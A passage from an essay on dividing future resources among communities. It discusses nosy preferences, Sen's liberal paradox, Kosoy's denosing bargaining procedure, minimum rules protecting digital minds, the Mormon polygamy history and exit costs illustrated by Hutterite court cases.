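Early bargains are also risky for people who haven't finished working out what they value. A family might sell its galaxies for a house by the sea, reflect for a century, and conclude that it should have used them to create happy lives. Leasing the galaxies instead would let the family change its mind. But a tenant who had filled them with people would be reluctant to leave when the lease ended, and somebody would have to decide what happened to those people.

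## Preferences about what other communities do

Most of the bargains considered so far concern who holds which resources, but many people also care about what others do with theirs. Victoria, for example, wanted Paul to stop eating meat. This is a nosy preference, meaning a preference about what other people do or experience in their own sphere.

A partition can satisfy nearly everyone only if preferences about what other communities do are weak or easy to meet. Suppose ten communities have incompatible ideals, and each runs its own zone perfectly by its own standards. A community that cares 98% about its own zone and 2% about whether the other nine share its ideal gets 98% of what it wants. With weights of 10% and 90%, it gets only 10%, and better land or more computing power for its own zone would not raise that figure.

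Caring about other people causes this trouble only when it means wanting them to live in a way they wouldn't choose. Someone who wants strangers to have whatever those strangers want for themselves will like a partition as much as someone who never thinks about strangers.

Vanessa Kosoy, who proposed the private utopias described earlier, thinks that most people care little about what happens far from their own lives, though they may pretend to care more. If so, private utopias would give each person nearly everything they want. Kosoy's view is a guess about human psychology, and status is one reason to doubt it. *Stratified Utopia* points out that some ordinary values are comparative, and two people who each want the grandest estate can't both have it.

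*Stratified Utopia* also relies on firewalls to stop information about the stranger zones from reaching the more ordinary ones. A firewall would help someone who is disgusted to hear about a practice, but not someone who objects to the practice itself, who would probably want to know whether it was still going on.

### Two readers and one book

The economist Amartya Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, proved that even a very small amount of personal liberty can conflict with giving people what they unanimously prefer. He considered rules for choosing among outcomes and asked for three things:

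- The rule must work whatever people happen to prefer.
- If everyone prefers one outcome to another, the rule must not choose the second when the first is available. Economists call this the Pareto principle.
- At least two people must each have some personal matter, such as whether to sleep on their back or their belly, in which their own preference decides.

No rule can do all three. Sen's proof needs only two people, the Prude and the Lewd, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Suzumura (2007), in *Choice, Opportunities, and Procedures*, sets out their rankings:

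| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Prude | Nobody reads it | The Prude reads it | The Lewd reads it |
| The Lewd | The Prude reads it | The Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

The Prude would rather read the book himself than let the Lewd enjoy it. The Lewd would like to read it, but would prefer that the Prude had to read it instead.

If the choice is between the Prude reading the book and nobody reading it, the matter is the Prude's own business. He prefers that nobody read it, so "nobody" beats "Prude". If the choice is between the Lewd reading it and nobody reading it, the Lewd decides, so "Lewd" beats "nobody". And both men would rather the Prude read it than the Lewd, so by the Pareto principle "Prude" beats "Lewd". Writing ≻ for "beats", the result is a cycle:

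Prude ≻ Lewd ≻ nobody ≻ Prude.

Every outcome loses to another one, so the rule can't choose any of them.

In a partition, the Prude and the Lewd would each control their own reading. The Lewd would read the book and the Prude would not, although both would prefer that the Prude read it instead. Separate zones can therefore produce a result that everyone likes less than another available one. The economist Ben Fine noticed in 1975 that the case resembles the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each make the best choice for themselves and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

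The science site Mapping Ignorance reports that the philosopher Hun Chung has extended the theorem to people who describe the same events in different ways. By that account, the theorem applies even if the two men see the book so differently that they aren't really ranking the same outcomes. Communities that disagree about whether a ceremony is worship or abuse would face the same problem.

### Trading away a right

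Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude* (2009) calls Sen's argument "really bad" because he seems to think the aim of liberalism is to produce "Millian poster children", model individuals of the kind John Stuart Mill admired. If liberalism only means that people may decide for themselves, the Prude can decide to make a deal.

The philosopher Allan Gibbard developed a version of this reply in 1974. In his system, people can waive their rights, and they do so when using them would backfire. If the Prude refuses the book, the Lewd will use his own right and read it, which the Prude likes less than reading it himself. The Prude therefore waives his right to refuse. The Lewd has no reason to waive his, since an unread book is the outcome he likes least. Once the Prude's right is waived, no outcome beats "Prude", so the Prude reads the book and the cycle disappears. Gibbard proved that a rule can respect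 both rights of this kind and the Pareto principle, whatever people prefer.

The proof depends on Gibbard's condition that people waive a right even if using it would leave them no better or worse off. Jerry Kelly objected that using the right does not harm people in that position, and proposed that they waive a right only if using it would leave them worse off. But Suzumura proved that no rule can satisfy the revised version for all possible preferences.

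A contract also has to be kept after both sides have agreed to it. Once the Lewd has handed over the book, the Prude would do best to leave it closed and say he had read it, so somebody would have to check and punish him if he cheated. An AI could do this reliably, but only by watching what he reads at home, which would intrude on the private sphere it is supposed to protect. Such contracts could also tempt people into extortion, where they take up a practice because others will pay them to stop.

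Harel and Nitzan later proposed that the Prude and the Lewd swap their rights, so that each controls whether the other reads the novel. Suzumura replies that this is paternalism, which a liberal might consider the worst kind of despotism. This objection seems too harsh for a deal between two adults about one novel, but it is more convincing if a community sells its neighbours permanent control over how its members worship.

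*Liberal Rights in a Pareto-optimal Code* suggests applying the Pareto principle first to the choice of a code of rights, and after that only to choices that comply with the code. In a partition, communities would look for rules they all prefer, and wouldn't reopen them whenever two neighbours both wanted an exception.

Sen's solution was to limit the Pareto principle. He defined a liberal as someone who doesn't ask for a preference to count when it conflicts with other people's choices about their own affairs. A liberal Prude would still rather read the book himself than let the Lewd have it, but he wouldn't want that preference to influence the decision. The preference for "Prude" over "Lewd" would then no longer count as unanimous, and the Lewd would get the book. One liberal is enough to prevent the paradox, as long as people's rights don't conflict with one another. Gibbard showed that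 they can. If one town wants its houses to be the same colour as its neighbour's, and the neighbour wants to be different, one of them will always want to repaint.

### The case for ignoring nosy preferences

Sen's liberals voluntarily hold back their nosy preferences, but the designers of a partition could instead ignore all such preferences. Ronald Dworkin gave a reason for doing so in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977). He distinguished personal preferences, about what a person gets, from external preferences, about what other people get, and he thought counting external preferences gives some people more than their fair weight.

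Suppose a town has to choose between a swimming pool and a theatre. Forty residents want to swim, 50 want to see plays, and 20 would use neither but admire athletes. The pool wins the vote by 60 to 50 because the admirers side with the swimmers. Their external preference is kindly, but if they despised actors instead, the theatregoers would lose because their neighbours looked down on them. Dworkin objected to counting external preferences in both cases.

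The economist John Harsanyi, in *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, excludes fewer preferences. He bases morality on people's "true" preferences, which they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in a good state of mind for choosing. These are close to idealized values. Harsanyi accepts that they might still include "sadism, envy, resentment, and malice", but he excludes these antisocial preferences. He argues that our obligations to other people come from general goodwill towards them, and that no amount of goodwill towards one person could oblige us to help that person hurt someone else out of spite. He still counts malicious people as members of the moral community and excludes only the malicious part of their personality.

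Dworkin's exclusion would cover the Prude, but Harsanyi's might not, because the Prude may sincerely believe that the book will harm the Lewd. Harsanyi also admits that he knows of no clear criterion for separating legitimate from illegitimate interests, and says finding one would be a major step forward.

### Nosy preferences that are moral convictions

An abolitionist in Boston in 1850 wanted people in Georgia to stop owning slaves. By the planters' standards this was a nosy preference, and under a rule against such preferences, it would not have counted.

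A defender of the rule can reply that slavery was never the planters' private business. If the enslaved people had had a full say, their own preferences would have been enough to condemn it, without counting the views of people in Boston. This is a good reply when the victims can speak and have a share of power. But animals and minds created inside a private zone have no vote, so only outsiders can object on their behalf. If nosy preferences were ignored, these victims would depend on whatever minimum rules bind every zone.

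The rule is easier to defend for practices that affect only consenting adults. Even there, it isn't neutral towards missionaries, and neither is Nozick's framework. But counting missionaries' concern for other people's souls would give the most control over other people's lives to whoever cares most about controlling them. Kosoy gives the example of a majority who find gay sex disgusting and don't want it to happen anywhere. Kosoy would rather put up with objectionable things far away than live under other people's control.

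### Kosoy's denosing operator

Kosoy's bargaining procedure is a compromise between counting nosy preferences (preferences about other people's experiences) and ignoring them. An AI first finds a settlement as if nobody had such preferences. People can then use their full preferences to improve on it, but only with everyone's agreement.

Let *x*ᵢ be everything that person *i* experiences, *x*₋ᵢ everything that the other people experience, and *y* everything else that anyone cares about. The person's utility *u* can depend on all three. Kosoy's "denosing operator" *D*ᵢ replaces it with

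(*D*ᵢ*u*)(*x*ᵢ, *x*₋ᵢ, *y*) = max over *x*′ of *u*(*x*ᵢ, *x*′, *y*).

Here *x*′ stands for any experiences the other people might have. The formula replaces their actual experiences with the ones person *i* would most like them to have. Since these imagined experiences are always ideal for person *i*, person *i* has nothing to gain by bargaining over what the others actually experience.

In the first round, the AI looks for a bargain using these altered utilities, with everyone dying as the disagreement point. It then calculates how good the resulting settlement is for each person under their real utility, which includes their nosy preferences. Those values become the disagreement point for the second round, in which people bargain with their real utilities.

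Suppose Greta and Hal each get 10 points from a comfortable life and 0 from death. Hal gains 6 points from drinking and 1 from gambling. Greta gains 1 from long religious fasts. But Greta loses 6 points if Hal drinks and 3 if he gambles, and Hal loses 3 if Greta fasts.

If they bargained only once, with their real utilities and Nash's rule of maximising the product of gains, all three activities would stop. Each would have 10 points, for a product of 100. Allowing Hal to drink would give him 16 and Greta 4, for a product of 64.

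With denosing, Greta's altered utility is calculated as if Hal never drinks or gambles, and Hal's as if Greta never fasts. Neither has any reason to restrict the other in the first round, so both do as they like. By their real utilities, Greta gets 2 points and Hal gets 14. In the second round, Greta gives up fasting in return for Hal giving up gambling, and each gains 2 points.

| | Hal drinks | Hal gambles | Greta fasts | Greta's points | Hal's points |
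|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One round, real utilities | No | No | No | 10 | 10 |
| After the first round with denosing | Yes | Yes | Yes | 2 | 14 |
| After the second round | Yes | No | No | 4 | 16 |

Hal keeps the drinking that matters most to him, because Greta can't offer him enough to give it up. The procedure protects Hal, but it leaves Greta with less than half of what a single round would have given her. In Sen's example, the first round would give the Lewd the book, and the second would let the two men agree that the Prude should read it instead. Kosoy's procedure therefore allows trades like Gibbard's, starting from a position in which people control their own lives.

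The operator leaves some moral objections in place. It idealizes only the experiences of the people who take part in the bargain, who for Kosoy are the people alive when the AI starts work. If Hal created a mind, its feelings would belong to *y*, which the formula leaves unchanged. Greta's objection to Hal creating someone to torment would therefore count in the first round, unlike her objection to his drinking.

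### Copies, scapegoats and lies

Separating one person's experiences from another's may be impossible. A commenter imagined someone who wants to experience, in every detail, what it is like for an enemy to suffer. Such an experience might contain a working copy of the enemy. If the AI treats the copy as part of the first person's experience, it allows the suffering in the first round, and the enemy can stop it only by offering something better in the second. If the AI treats the copy as the enemy and gives it what the enemy wants, someone who hoped to experience Hitler's suffering would instead experience Hitler's wildest fantasies coming true.

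Kosoy hopes that a more rigorous theory could put the running of other people's minds out of bounds, so that almost any experience would count as satisfying the wish to see an enemy suffer, but admits that the theory has unsolved problems. The commenter doubts that it would stop someone who asked for strong evidence that the sufferer was really the enemy. People might also merge their minds in the future, which would make it unclear where one person's experiences end.

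Denosing gives more protection to people whom millions want to see punished. In a single round under Nash's rule, tiny gains for a large crowd can outweigh a terrible loss for one person. If a celebrity's misery increases a million people's gains by 0.001% each, the product of those gains grows by a factor of about 22,000, enough to justify cutting the celebrity's own gain to a ten-thousandth of its size. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution does better, because it maximizes the smallest fraction that anyone gets of their maximum gain. With denosing, the crowd's wish doesn't count in the first round, and the celebrity can refuse any worse deal in the second.

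Some people might still block any bargain. Someone who thinks that no amount of happiness can justify any suffering may prefer everyone's death to every world on offer. For such people Kosoy suggests amplified denosing, which assumes that *y* is also as they would like. The AI couldn't apply this to everybody, because then there would be no basis for choosing *y*. It would also exclude objections to cruelty towards created minds. The commenter worried that a test for extreme views would catch altruists who accept a risk of extinction because they fear suffering on a vast scale. Kosoy is willing to use amplified denosing on people who would truly insist on extinction, and thinks there are few of them.

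All this assumes that the AI knows what people want, but people have reasons to mislead it. Hal could pretend to love gambling so that Greta would have to offer more to stop it. Kosoy suggests giving each person an AI lawyer that bargains as well as possible on their behalf. Clients could then be honest with their lawyers, and skilled negotiators would have no advantage. But the lawyers would still lie to one another. A lawyer could claim that its client would rather die than accept a mediocre settlement, in order to force a better one. If every lawyer bluffs a little, they might reach no agreement at all. If failing to agree would really be milder than death, the lawyers would have less to fear from bluffing and would probably bluff more.

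Kosoy agrees that this isn't a satisfactory solution. The AI could instead read people's values from brain scans, or learn them from records made before anyone had a reason to lie. Old records may not contain enough information, though, and even a perfect lie detector might miss people who have deceived themselves.

### Groups whose deepest value concerns everyone

Honest reporting wouldn't help a group that cares most about how everyone else lives. Suppose a faith with 1% of the population believes that everyone should keep its day of rest. In a partition, its own members keep it and nobody else has to. The faith gets 1% of what it wants if it values each observant person equally, and nothing if it believes that a single violation anywhere ruins the outcome. The first round of Kosoy's procedure would treat it as completely satisfied in either case.

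The faith could offer other communities resources to rest on that day, starting with those that mind least. With 1% of the resources, it would soon run out of things to offer, and it would probably have to neglect its own zone to make these trades. It would also have to give up on imposing the day by force, and its neighbours would count that as one of the main benefits of the partition. It could still try to persuade them, but only where they let its missionaries in. In Alexander's Archipelago, a community could refuse to hear the missionaries at all.

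## Minimum rules that bind every community

A town does its neighbours little harm by ignoring their day of rest, but they would find it harder to tolerate if it tortured its prisoners. Most designs for a partition therefore include floor rules, minimum rules that bind every zone whatever its values. In Alexander's Archipelago, for example, no community may invade another, and Kosoy would forbid anyone to simulate an existing person without that person's consent. People disagree much more about which other rules to add.

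### Offended neighbours and victims

John Stuart Mill argued in 1859 that offence alone never justifies a ban. In *Of the Limits to the Authority of Society over the Individual*, a chapter of *On Liberty*, he imagines a mostly Muslim country that wants to forbid pork. The majority find eating it revolting and sincerely believe God forbids it. The ban wouldn't be religious persecution, since no religion requires people to eat pork. Mill thinks the only good objection is that the public has no business interfering with what individuals eat. He adds that Protestants who reject this principle can't consistently object when Catholic Spain outlaws Protestant worship as an insult to God.

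Mill also rejects a temperance campaigner's claim that the drink trade violated his "social rights" by causing disorder and misery around him. Mill replies that such a right would let everyone demand perfect behaviour from everyone else.

This argument doesn't protect a torturer, because the victims have a complaint. Dissenters can voice their own complaints, if anyone outside the community can hear them, but animals and created minds have to rely on outsiders to speak for them. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that oppressed groups have often won better treatment by protesting and striking, which chickens can't do. Designers could also make digital minds that never complain about their servitude and even enjoy it, though it would still be bad.

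People can disagree about who is a victim. A commenter on *Stratified Utopia* imagines one person who sees wild nature as full of suffering and another who sees life in a fully AI-managed environment as a kind of torture. Each could claim to speak for the victims in the other's zone. A minimum rule against animal suffering might abolish the second person's wilderness, and a rule against managed lives would prohibit the managed environment that the first person sees as the remedy.

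### How much to require

Kukathas would require very little of communities. Norton explains that Kukathas values toleration for its own sake, because it keeps the peace and spares people the anguish of acting against their conscience. Other liberals, such as Will Kymlicka, value toleration only as far as it supports personal autonomy, so they would not tolerate a group that restricted its members' religious freedom.

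In the Open University's *Chandran Kukathas on Varieties of Multiculturalism*, Kukathas calls female genital mutilation a terrible practice but says that, in principle, a liberal has to tolerate it and rely on persuasion. If people tolerate only what they find tolerable, he argues, they are already deciding for others what a good life is. He also thinks bans can backfire. By his account, a Seattle hospital once offered a family a harmless symbolic cut for their daughter, but a public outcry stopped this. The parents went back to Somalia, where, he suggests, she suffered the full procedure.

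Kukathas is right that whoever sets the minimum rules will set them by their own values, and people may join a partition to escape that kind of judgement. But he sets a limit too, since he says there may be good reason to stop parents who train their children as pickpockets. He would therefore use force to protect strangers from theft, but only persuasion to help the daughter.

Critics fear that Kukathas's society would become a "mosaic of tyrannies". Crooked Timber's *Thinking About Groups* (2017) shows that oppression can arise without a tyrant. In its example, all the white families in a town agree not to hire, sell to or share a room with the one Black family, and they shun any white person who refuses to join in. Everyone is using their freedom of association, and the arrangement could last indefinitely. Norton, who otherwise sympathises with Kukathas, would add a few rules, including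 one requiring medical care for children whose parents refuse it.

John Rawls proposed a longer list for relations between whole societies in *The Law of Peoples* (1999). It includes these human rights:

- life, including security and the means of subsistence
- freedom from slavery, serfdom and forced occupation
- enough liberty of conscience to ensure freedom of religion and thought
- personal property
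- formal equality, so that the law treats similar cases alike

Societies that gravely violate these rights may face sanctions or even intervention. Rawls thinks liberal societies should respect non-liberal ones that honour these rights, keep the peace and consult their own people. Kazanistan, his imaginary example of such a society, reserves its highest offices for Muslims but lets followers of other religions worship freely.

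Rawls's list is attractive mainly because many non-liberal communities could accept it without giving up their way of life. But Rawls tests it by asking what the representatives of whole peoples would accept. The list would protect dissenters from slavery but not from a lifetime of lower status. A Christian in Kazanistan, for example, might want the right to hold high office, but no representative would speak for Christians separately.

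Brian Barry wanted a fuller liberal minimum. In *Culture and Equality* (2001), he argues that a group's culture does not excuse it from laws that protect its members. Adults could still obey a strict church if they took part voluntarily and had the means to leave. Barry's best argument is that a girl's interest in not being beaten or married off doesn't depend on her parents' culture, so her legal protection shouldn't either. However, a full liberal minimum may forbid the practices that led some communities to want their own zone. Any mistake in it would also apply in every zone, so people couldn't see a different rule work better elsewhere.

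### Who could agree

In *Varied Moral World*, the political theorist Bhikhu Parekh calls polygamy, forced marriage and the general suppression of women evil on "any conceivable moral ground". If he is right, everyone could accept quite a long list of minimum rules. But nineteenth-century Mormons went to prison over plural marriage because they believed God had commanded it. Parekh is responding to Susan Okin, who objects to letting a minority culture's leaders, almost always men, be its only spokesmen. The leaders of a zone might reject a minimum rule that many of its women would welcome.

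Communities can accept some rules out of self-interest. For example, a ban on slavery protects all their members, because any of them might one day travel or be captured. Self-interest doesn't support a ban on tormenting created minds, which protects none of the people negotiating the rules, so someone has to want that ban for the victims' sake.

Moorhouse and MacAskill think that a minority who care about digital minds could compensate others for treating them better, if doing so takes few enough resources. Suppose there are 100 equal zones, and people in only ten of them care. If decent treatment takes 1% of the resources of each of the other 90 zones, the ten can compensate them all by giving up 9% of their own. If it takes 20%, compensation would require 18 zones' worth of resources, which is more than the ten have.

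Trading resources for decent treatment can also invite threats. Someone indifferent to animals could threaten to mistreat vast numbers of them unless people who care about them hand over resources. Under a minimum rule agreed before the division, such threats would be illegal and nobody would have to give up resources for decent treatment. But Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that every side would accept a legal system that reliably prevented threats, since those who expect to gain from making them would be worse off.

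### The Mormon polygamy case

Mill tested his principle on the Mormons, who had settled in the Utah desert after mobs drove them out of their earlier homes. He thought polygamy oppressed women, but he also thought the wives had entered it as voluntarily as other women entered marriage, because the wider world had taught them that marriage was the one thing they needed. He argued that outsiders should leave the Mormons alone as long as they attacked nobody and let dissatisfied people leave, and as long as the sufferers did not ask other communities for help. Critics could send missionaries, but he denied that "any community has a right to force another to be civilised".

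In 1862 the US Congress made bigamy in the federal territories punishable by up to five years in prison. The courts convicted George Reynolds, a Utah resident, of taking a second wife while still married to his first. According to the Bill of Rights Institute's *Reynolds v. United States (1879)*, the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law. It reasoned that the Constitution protects religious belief but does not excuse people from obeying criminal laws, because otherwise a believer could claim a right to human sacrifice.

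Congress made polygamy a felony in 1882 and took the vote from polygamists. In 1887 it dissolved the Mormon church as a legal body and confiscated most of its property. A court-appointed receiver seized land, shares, cash and 30,158 sheep. According to the New-York Historical Society, Congress also took the vote from every woman in Utah, including the wives that opponents of polygamy said they wanted to free. The Supreme Court upheld the dissolution and confiscation in 1890, calling a community organised around polygamy "in a measure, a return to barbarism" in a judgment reproduced by OpenJurist.

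Officials also targeted people who had only one wife. *The Political Background of the Woodruff Manifesto* (Lyman, 1991) describes an Idaho law that denied the vote to every believing Mormon. The Supreme Court upheld it in 1890, and members of Congress introduced bills to impose the same ban elsewhere. Frank Cannon, a Mormon newspaper editor, told a Senate committee that an earlier law had punished his parents for an act, while the new bill would punish his generation "for a thought".

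The Mormons had votes to offer. Republican leaders wanted support in the West, and one of them, James Blaine, helped stall the bills. But he warned that the relief would be temporary unless the church changed its marriage practices. By the end of June 1890 its leaders had privately ruled out new plural marriages within the United States. In September a government attorney seemed to be looking for a way to seize the temples. The church's president, Wilford Woodruff, wrote in his diary that he had to act for "the temporal salvation of the Church". He then issued the Manifesto, which advised members not to enter any marriage the law forbade. Utah became a state in 1896, on its seventh petition, with a ban on polygamy in its constitution.

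Under pressure, the church changed its practice before its leaders changed their beliefs. Utah's governor complained that the Manifesto never admitted polygamy was wrong, and several apostles planned to keep living with the wives they already had.

Living in a remote desert did not protect the Mormons from a strong majority that considered polygamy an outrage and believed it had victims. Utah did not fully test partition, though, because as a territory it had no secure right to govern itself. The Supreme Court held that Congress had complete power over it. The Mormons wanted statehood partly because locally elected officials would then enforce the marriage laws.

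Supporters of intervention could say that the church had openly defended polygamy since 1852 and that persuasion had not ended it. That might justify a ban on new plural marriages, but it doesn't justify taking the vote from people for what they believed. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Late Corporation of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints* notes that lawyers now consider the 1887 act unconstitutional. The Supreme Court did not disown part of its Idaho ruling until 1996, according to a passage reprinted by Princeton University. A partition may therefore need limits on how harshly the majority can enforce a floor rule, as well as agreement on the rule itself.

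### Why scale matters

Nineteenth-century Utah could mistreat only the people who lived there, whereas a zone with enough computing power could create new victims in the form of digital minds. It could also multiply them quickly because software is easy to copy, as *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* notes.

If the Sun's power output were divided equally, each person would get about 4 × 10¹⁶ watts. A human brain runs on about 20 watts. If digital minds were equally efficient, one person's share could run 2 × 10¹⁵ of them, roughly 250,000 times the human population. In about a day, these minds would together live through more years of experience than all the humans in history. If they were suffering, one person's zone could soon contain more suffering than all of human history.

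Whether a rare abuse outweighs everything else depends on how people compare suffering with happiness. Let *p* be the share of resources that goes into creating suffering, and let *w* be how much a unit of resources spent that way counts against a unit spent well. The total value is then

(1 − *p*) − *pw*.

If one zone in 1,000 is abusive and *w* is 1, the total is 0.998, so almost nothing is lost. If *w* is 1,000, the total falls to −0.001, because the abusive zone slightly outweighs the other 999. A person might use a high *w* because they think suffering matters more than happiness, or because suffering turns out to take fewer resources to produce. They would then have reason to reject any partition without a rule against this abuse, however good their own zone would be.

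The rule wouldn't have to work perfectly. If it prevented 99 of every 100 abuses, the total would return to about 0.99 even when *w* is 1,000.

### Barring minds that suffer

A ban on creating minds that suffer would need a threshold, because some communities think hardship gives life meaning, and even a happy simulated child will sometimes scrape a knee. The ban could cover only severe, lasting suffering that the mind itself would want to end. But a designer could make a mind that never wanted its suffering to end, so the mind's own wishes can't be the only test.

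Inspectors would then have to recognise suffering, but they have no agreed theory of consciousness to apply, and a mind may suffer without showing it. A stricter rule could license only digital minds similar enough to human brains for inspectors to infer what they feel. If a person's neurons were replaced one at a time with chips that do exactly the same job, the person would keep reporting the same experiences. It would be strange if those experiences changed drastically without the person noticing, so the final digital brain probably feels much as the original did. Inspectors could monitor minds of this kind for the states that accompany suffering in humans. However, the rule would exclude most possible minds, including some that might suffer less than people do.

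Encryption could prevent inspection entirely. Fully homomorphic encryption lets a computer process encrypted data without decrypting it. According to *Ethics and anthropics of homomorphically encrypted*, there is no obvious way for an outsider to see what is happening inside such a computation without breaking the encryption, though anyone with the private key can read it. The framework authority would have to demand every zone's keys or forbid computing that it couldn't read. Either way, a rule meant to protect created minds would let a very powerful authority read the private thoughts of every digital resident.

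### What each rule costs

Every floor rule protects someone, but it also takes away something for which a community might have wanted a separate zone.

| Floor rule | Whom it protects | What some communities would lose |
|---|---|---|
| No slavery | Dissenters and captives | Forced labour |
| No severe suffering in created minds | Minds that may be unable to complain | Private computing and some simulations of harsh lives |
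| No cruelty to animals | Farm animals, and perhaps wild ones | Some farming, animal sacrifice and possibly wilderness |
| Equal legal rights for women | Women in patriarchal communities | Religious laws that give men authority |
| No plural marriage | Wives who had little real choice | A family life that some believe God commands |

Liberty Fund's *Liberty Matters* (2016) doubts that any arrangement can fully protect people from both local despots and a distant bureaucracy. The trade-off differs for each rule, however. Very few communities have torment as an ideal, so banning it would hardly reduce anyone's reason to partition, though everyone would lose some privacy to inspections. A ban on plural marriage would not affect most communities but could prevent a few from doing what they most wanted a zone for. Adults who object to plural marriage may also be able to leave, whereas a tormented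 created mind may have no way out of the computer that runs it.

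## The right to leave and what it costs

Most partition designs, including those of Nozick, Kukathas and Alexander, rely on the right to leave to protect people in matters the floor rules don't cover. People can accept this right without agreeing on how to live. An atheist may think a silent monastery wastes its members' lives, but if the monks could leave and don't, she has little reason to close it. The framework authority then only has to check that people can leave. Leaders who might lose members also have a reason to treat them well. And people who keep reflecting may come to want a different life, and they might have to move to find it.

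In Plato's *Crito*, Socrates speaks for the laws of Athens and says that any citizen who dislikes them may leave with his property, so a citizen who stays has agreed to obey. David Hume objected to this kind of argument in 1748. He thought a poor peasant who knew no foreign language and lived from day to day had no free choice about leaving. He compared the peasant to a man who wakes up on a ship at sea and can escape the captain only by jumping overboard.

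### How exit costs shield bad treatment

Let *h* be the value to a person of how their community treats them, and *a* the value of how the best zone that would admit them would treat them. Let *c* be the exit cost, which is everything they would lose by going, including property, family and standing. They leave only if

*a* − *h* > *c*.

A community can therefore treat a person worse and worse, until *h* = *a* − *c*, without losing them.

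Suppose the residents of a zone could get treatment worth $50,000 a year elsewhere, and expect to live another 20 years. We can measure all their losses, including lost friendships, by the money that would compensate for them, and spread the total evenly over the 20 years.

| Cost of leaving | Cost per year | Worst treatment residents would put up with |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | $50,000 a year |
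| $100,000 | $5,000 | $45,000 a year |
| $400,000 | $20,000 | $30,000 a year |
| $800,000 | $40,000 | $10,000 a year |

Older residents are easier to exploit because they have less time to recover the cost of leaving. Someone with only ten years left would put up with treatment that left them $10,000 a year worse off rather than pay $400,000 to leave.

Residents may have a lot to lose by leaving even if no one is exploiting them. People in a happy village, for example, would lose the company of neighbours they love. But if the village changed for the worse, the same affection would keep them there.

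Residents who can leave easily don't necessarily protect those who can't. Suppose 100 residents each produce $50,000 a year, which they could keep if they lived elsewhere, and their leaders must take the same amount from everyone. Leaving would cost half the residents $5,000 a year and the other half $40,000. If the leaders take $5,000 from each resident, everybody stays and the leaders collect $500,000. If they take $40,000 from each, half the residents leave, but the leaders collect $2 million from the rest.

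*An Organizational Coase Theorem* describes a trade-off between exit costs and constitutional constraints: the more members lose by leaving an organisation, the more its constitution has to limit what leaders may do. A chess club hardly needs a bill of rights because members lose little by quitting, but a settlement around a distant star would badly need one because anyone who left might never see their family again.

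### Exit and voice

People who are unhappy with a community can also stay and try to change it. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman called this "voice" and leaving "exit". The threat of exit can strengthen voice, because leaders have more reason to listen to people who might leave. But easy exit can weaken voice by removing the best critics. If the parents who care most about education move their children to private schools, the state schools lose the people most likely to demand improvements. In the zone where half the residents left, those who went might have been the ones to organise a protest.

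Exit and voice sometimes increase together. In 1989, after thousands of East Germans had escaped through Hungary, crowds marched in Leipzig, some chanting that they were staying. But people who would lose a lot by leaving may find it harder to speak up if their leaders can expel them for it.

### Three kinds of cost

Brian Barry divided exit costs into three kinds in *Culture and Equality*:

- **Intrinsic costs** are the loss of things that only membership can provide. A Catholic whom the church excommunicates, for example, loses the sacraments.
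- **Associative costs** arise when other people use their own freedom to choose their company, as when old friends stop visiting.
- **External costs** are losses that a group has no right to impose, such as getting a former member sacked from an unrelated job.

Barry wanted governments to act on external costs, because they can't remove intrinsic costs and could remove associative ones only by forcing people to be friends. Some cases are hard to classify. Randy Wall, a Calgary estate agent, said he lost his clients among Jehovah's Witnesses after his congregation expelled him. Each client was free to choose another agent, but a loss of clients would look external if a church organised a boycott to ruin someone who had left.

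Wall asked the courts to review his expulsion. Canadian Lawyer's *SCC says courts can't decide procedural fairness of religious organizations* reports that the Supreme Court of Canada refused in 2018 because judicial review applies only to public bodies. The court later ruled similarly against five people whom a Toronto church had expelled. They had complained that the church was doing too little about an allegedly heretical movement, according to infonews.ca's *Members of Ontario church cannot sue over expulsions from congregation*. Canadian courts will still intervene when an expulsion affects a legal right, such as a contractual right.

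### Hofer v. Hofer

Hutterites, a Christian group who live on communal farms, have far more to lose by leaving than clients do. Several members of the Interlake Colony in Manitoba left the Hutterite faith for the Radio Church of God. The colony expelled them, and they sued for a share of its property. Esau recounts in *The Judicial Resolution of Church Property Disputes* that the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the expulsions in 1970 and ruled that the former members had no claim to a share. The majority held that the farm, though prosperous, was "merely an arm of the church", so it was not a partnership whose members could take out their part of the profits.

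Hutterites agree to such terms when they become members. The Court of Appeal's *Reverend Joseph K. Wipf v. The Queen* (1975) sets out the rules of some Alberta colonies. Members give the colony all their labour, everything they own and anything they later inherit. In return they get food, clothing, housing and medical care for themselves and their families. People who leave take nothing, even if they brought property when they joined. The case arose because the government had taxed each member on an equal share of the colony's profits. The court allowed it to tax only the value of their keep, since members had no right to the profits.

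Justice Pigeon, dissenting in *Hofer v. Hofer*, argued that freedom of religion includes the freedom to abandon a religion, and that the colony's rules made this "as nearly impossible as can be". The majority's best defence is that a colony can't hold its goods in common if each member may withdraw a share. If 100 adults owned a farm worth $20 million, each person who left could demand $200,000, and those who stayed might have to sell their land.

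A smaller payment would avoid this. If three people a year left and the colony gave each of them $30,000, it would pay out less than 0.5% of its assets annually. The $30,000 might be enough for a leaver to rent a home and train for a job. The colony could tie the payment to years of work so that nobody joins just to collect it.

A fair procedure does not guarantee expelled members a share of their colony's property. In 1992 the Supreme Court cancelled expulsions at another Manitoba colony, Lakeside, because the members had not received adequate notice. The colony then gave proper notice and expelled them again. A Manitoba court upheld the new expulsions, and the former members got no share, though they had lived there all their lives. Esau contrasts this with an ordinary church dispute, in which the losing side loses the use of a building but its members keep their homes.

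After a schism split Manitoba's roughly 100 Hutterite colonies almost evenly, the leaders of both factions agreed to divide the disputed colonies' assets in proportion to numbers. Esau asks why courts shouldn't presume such a division in any church schism unless the church's documents forbid it. Under the traditional approach, one side gets everything. In an 1867 case, an Ontario judge suggested that a majority who had changed denominations couldn't keep their church even if only one member remained faithful to the original terms. Under a similar charter, a zone's residents would lose their claim to its resources if they changed their minds, even after careful reflection.

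A framework authority could therefore make up for part of what the expelled Hutterites lost. It could require a payment, lend them money, house them for a year and teach them a trade. It could not give them back their place in the colony or make their relatives welcome them.

### Okin's reply to Kukathas

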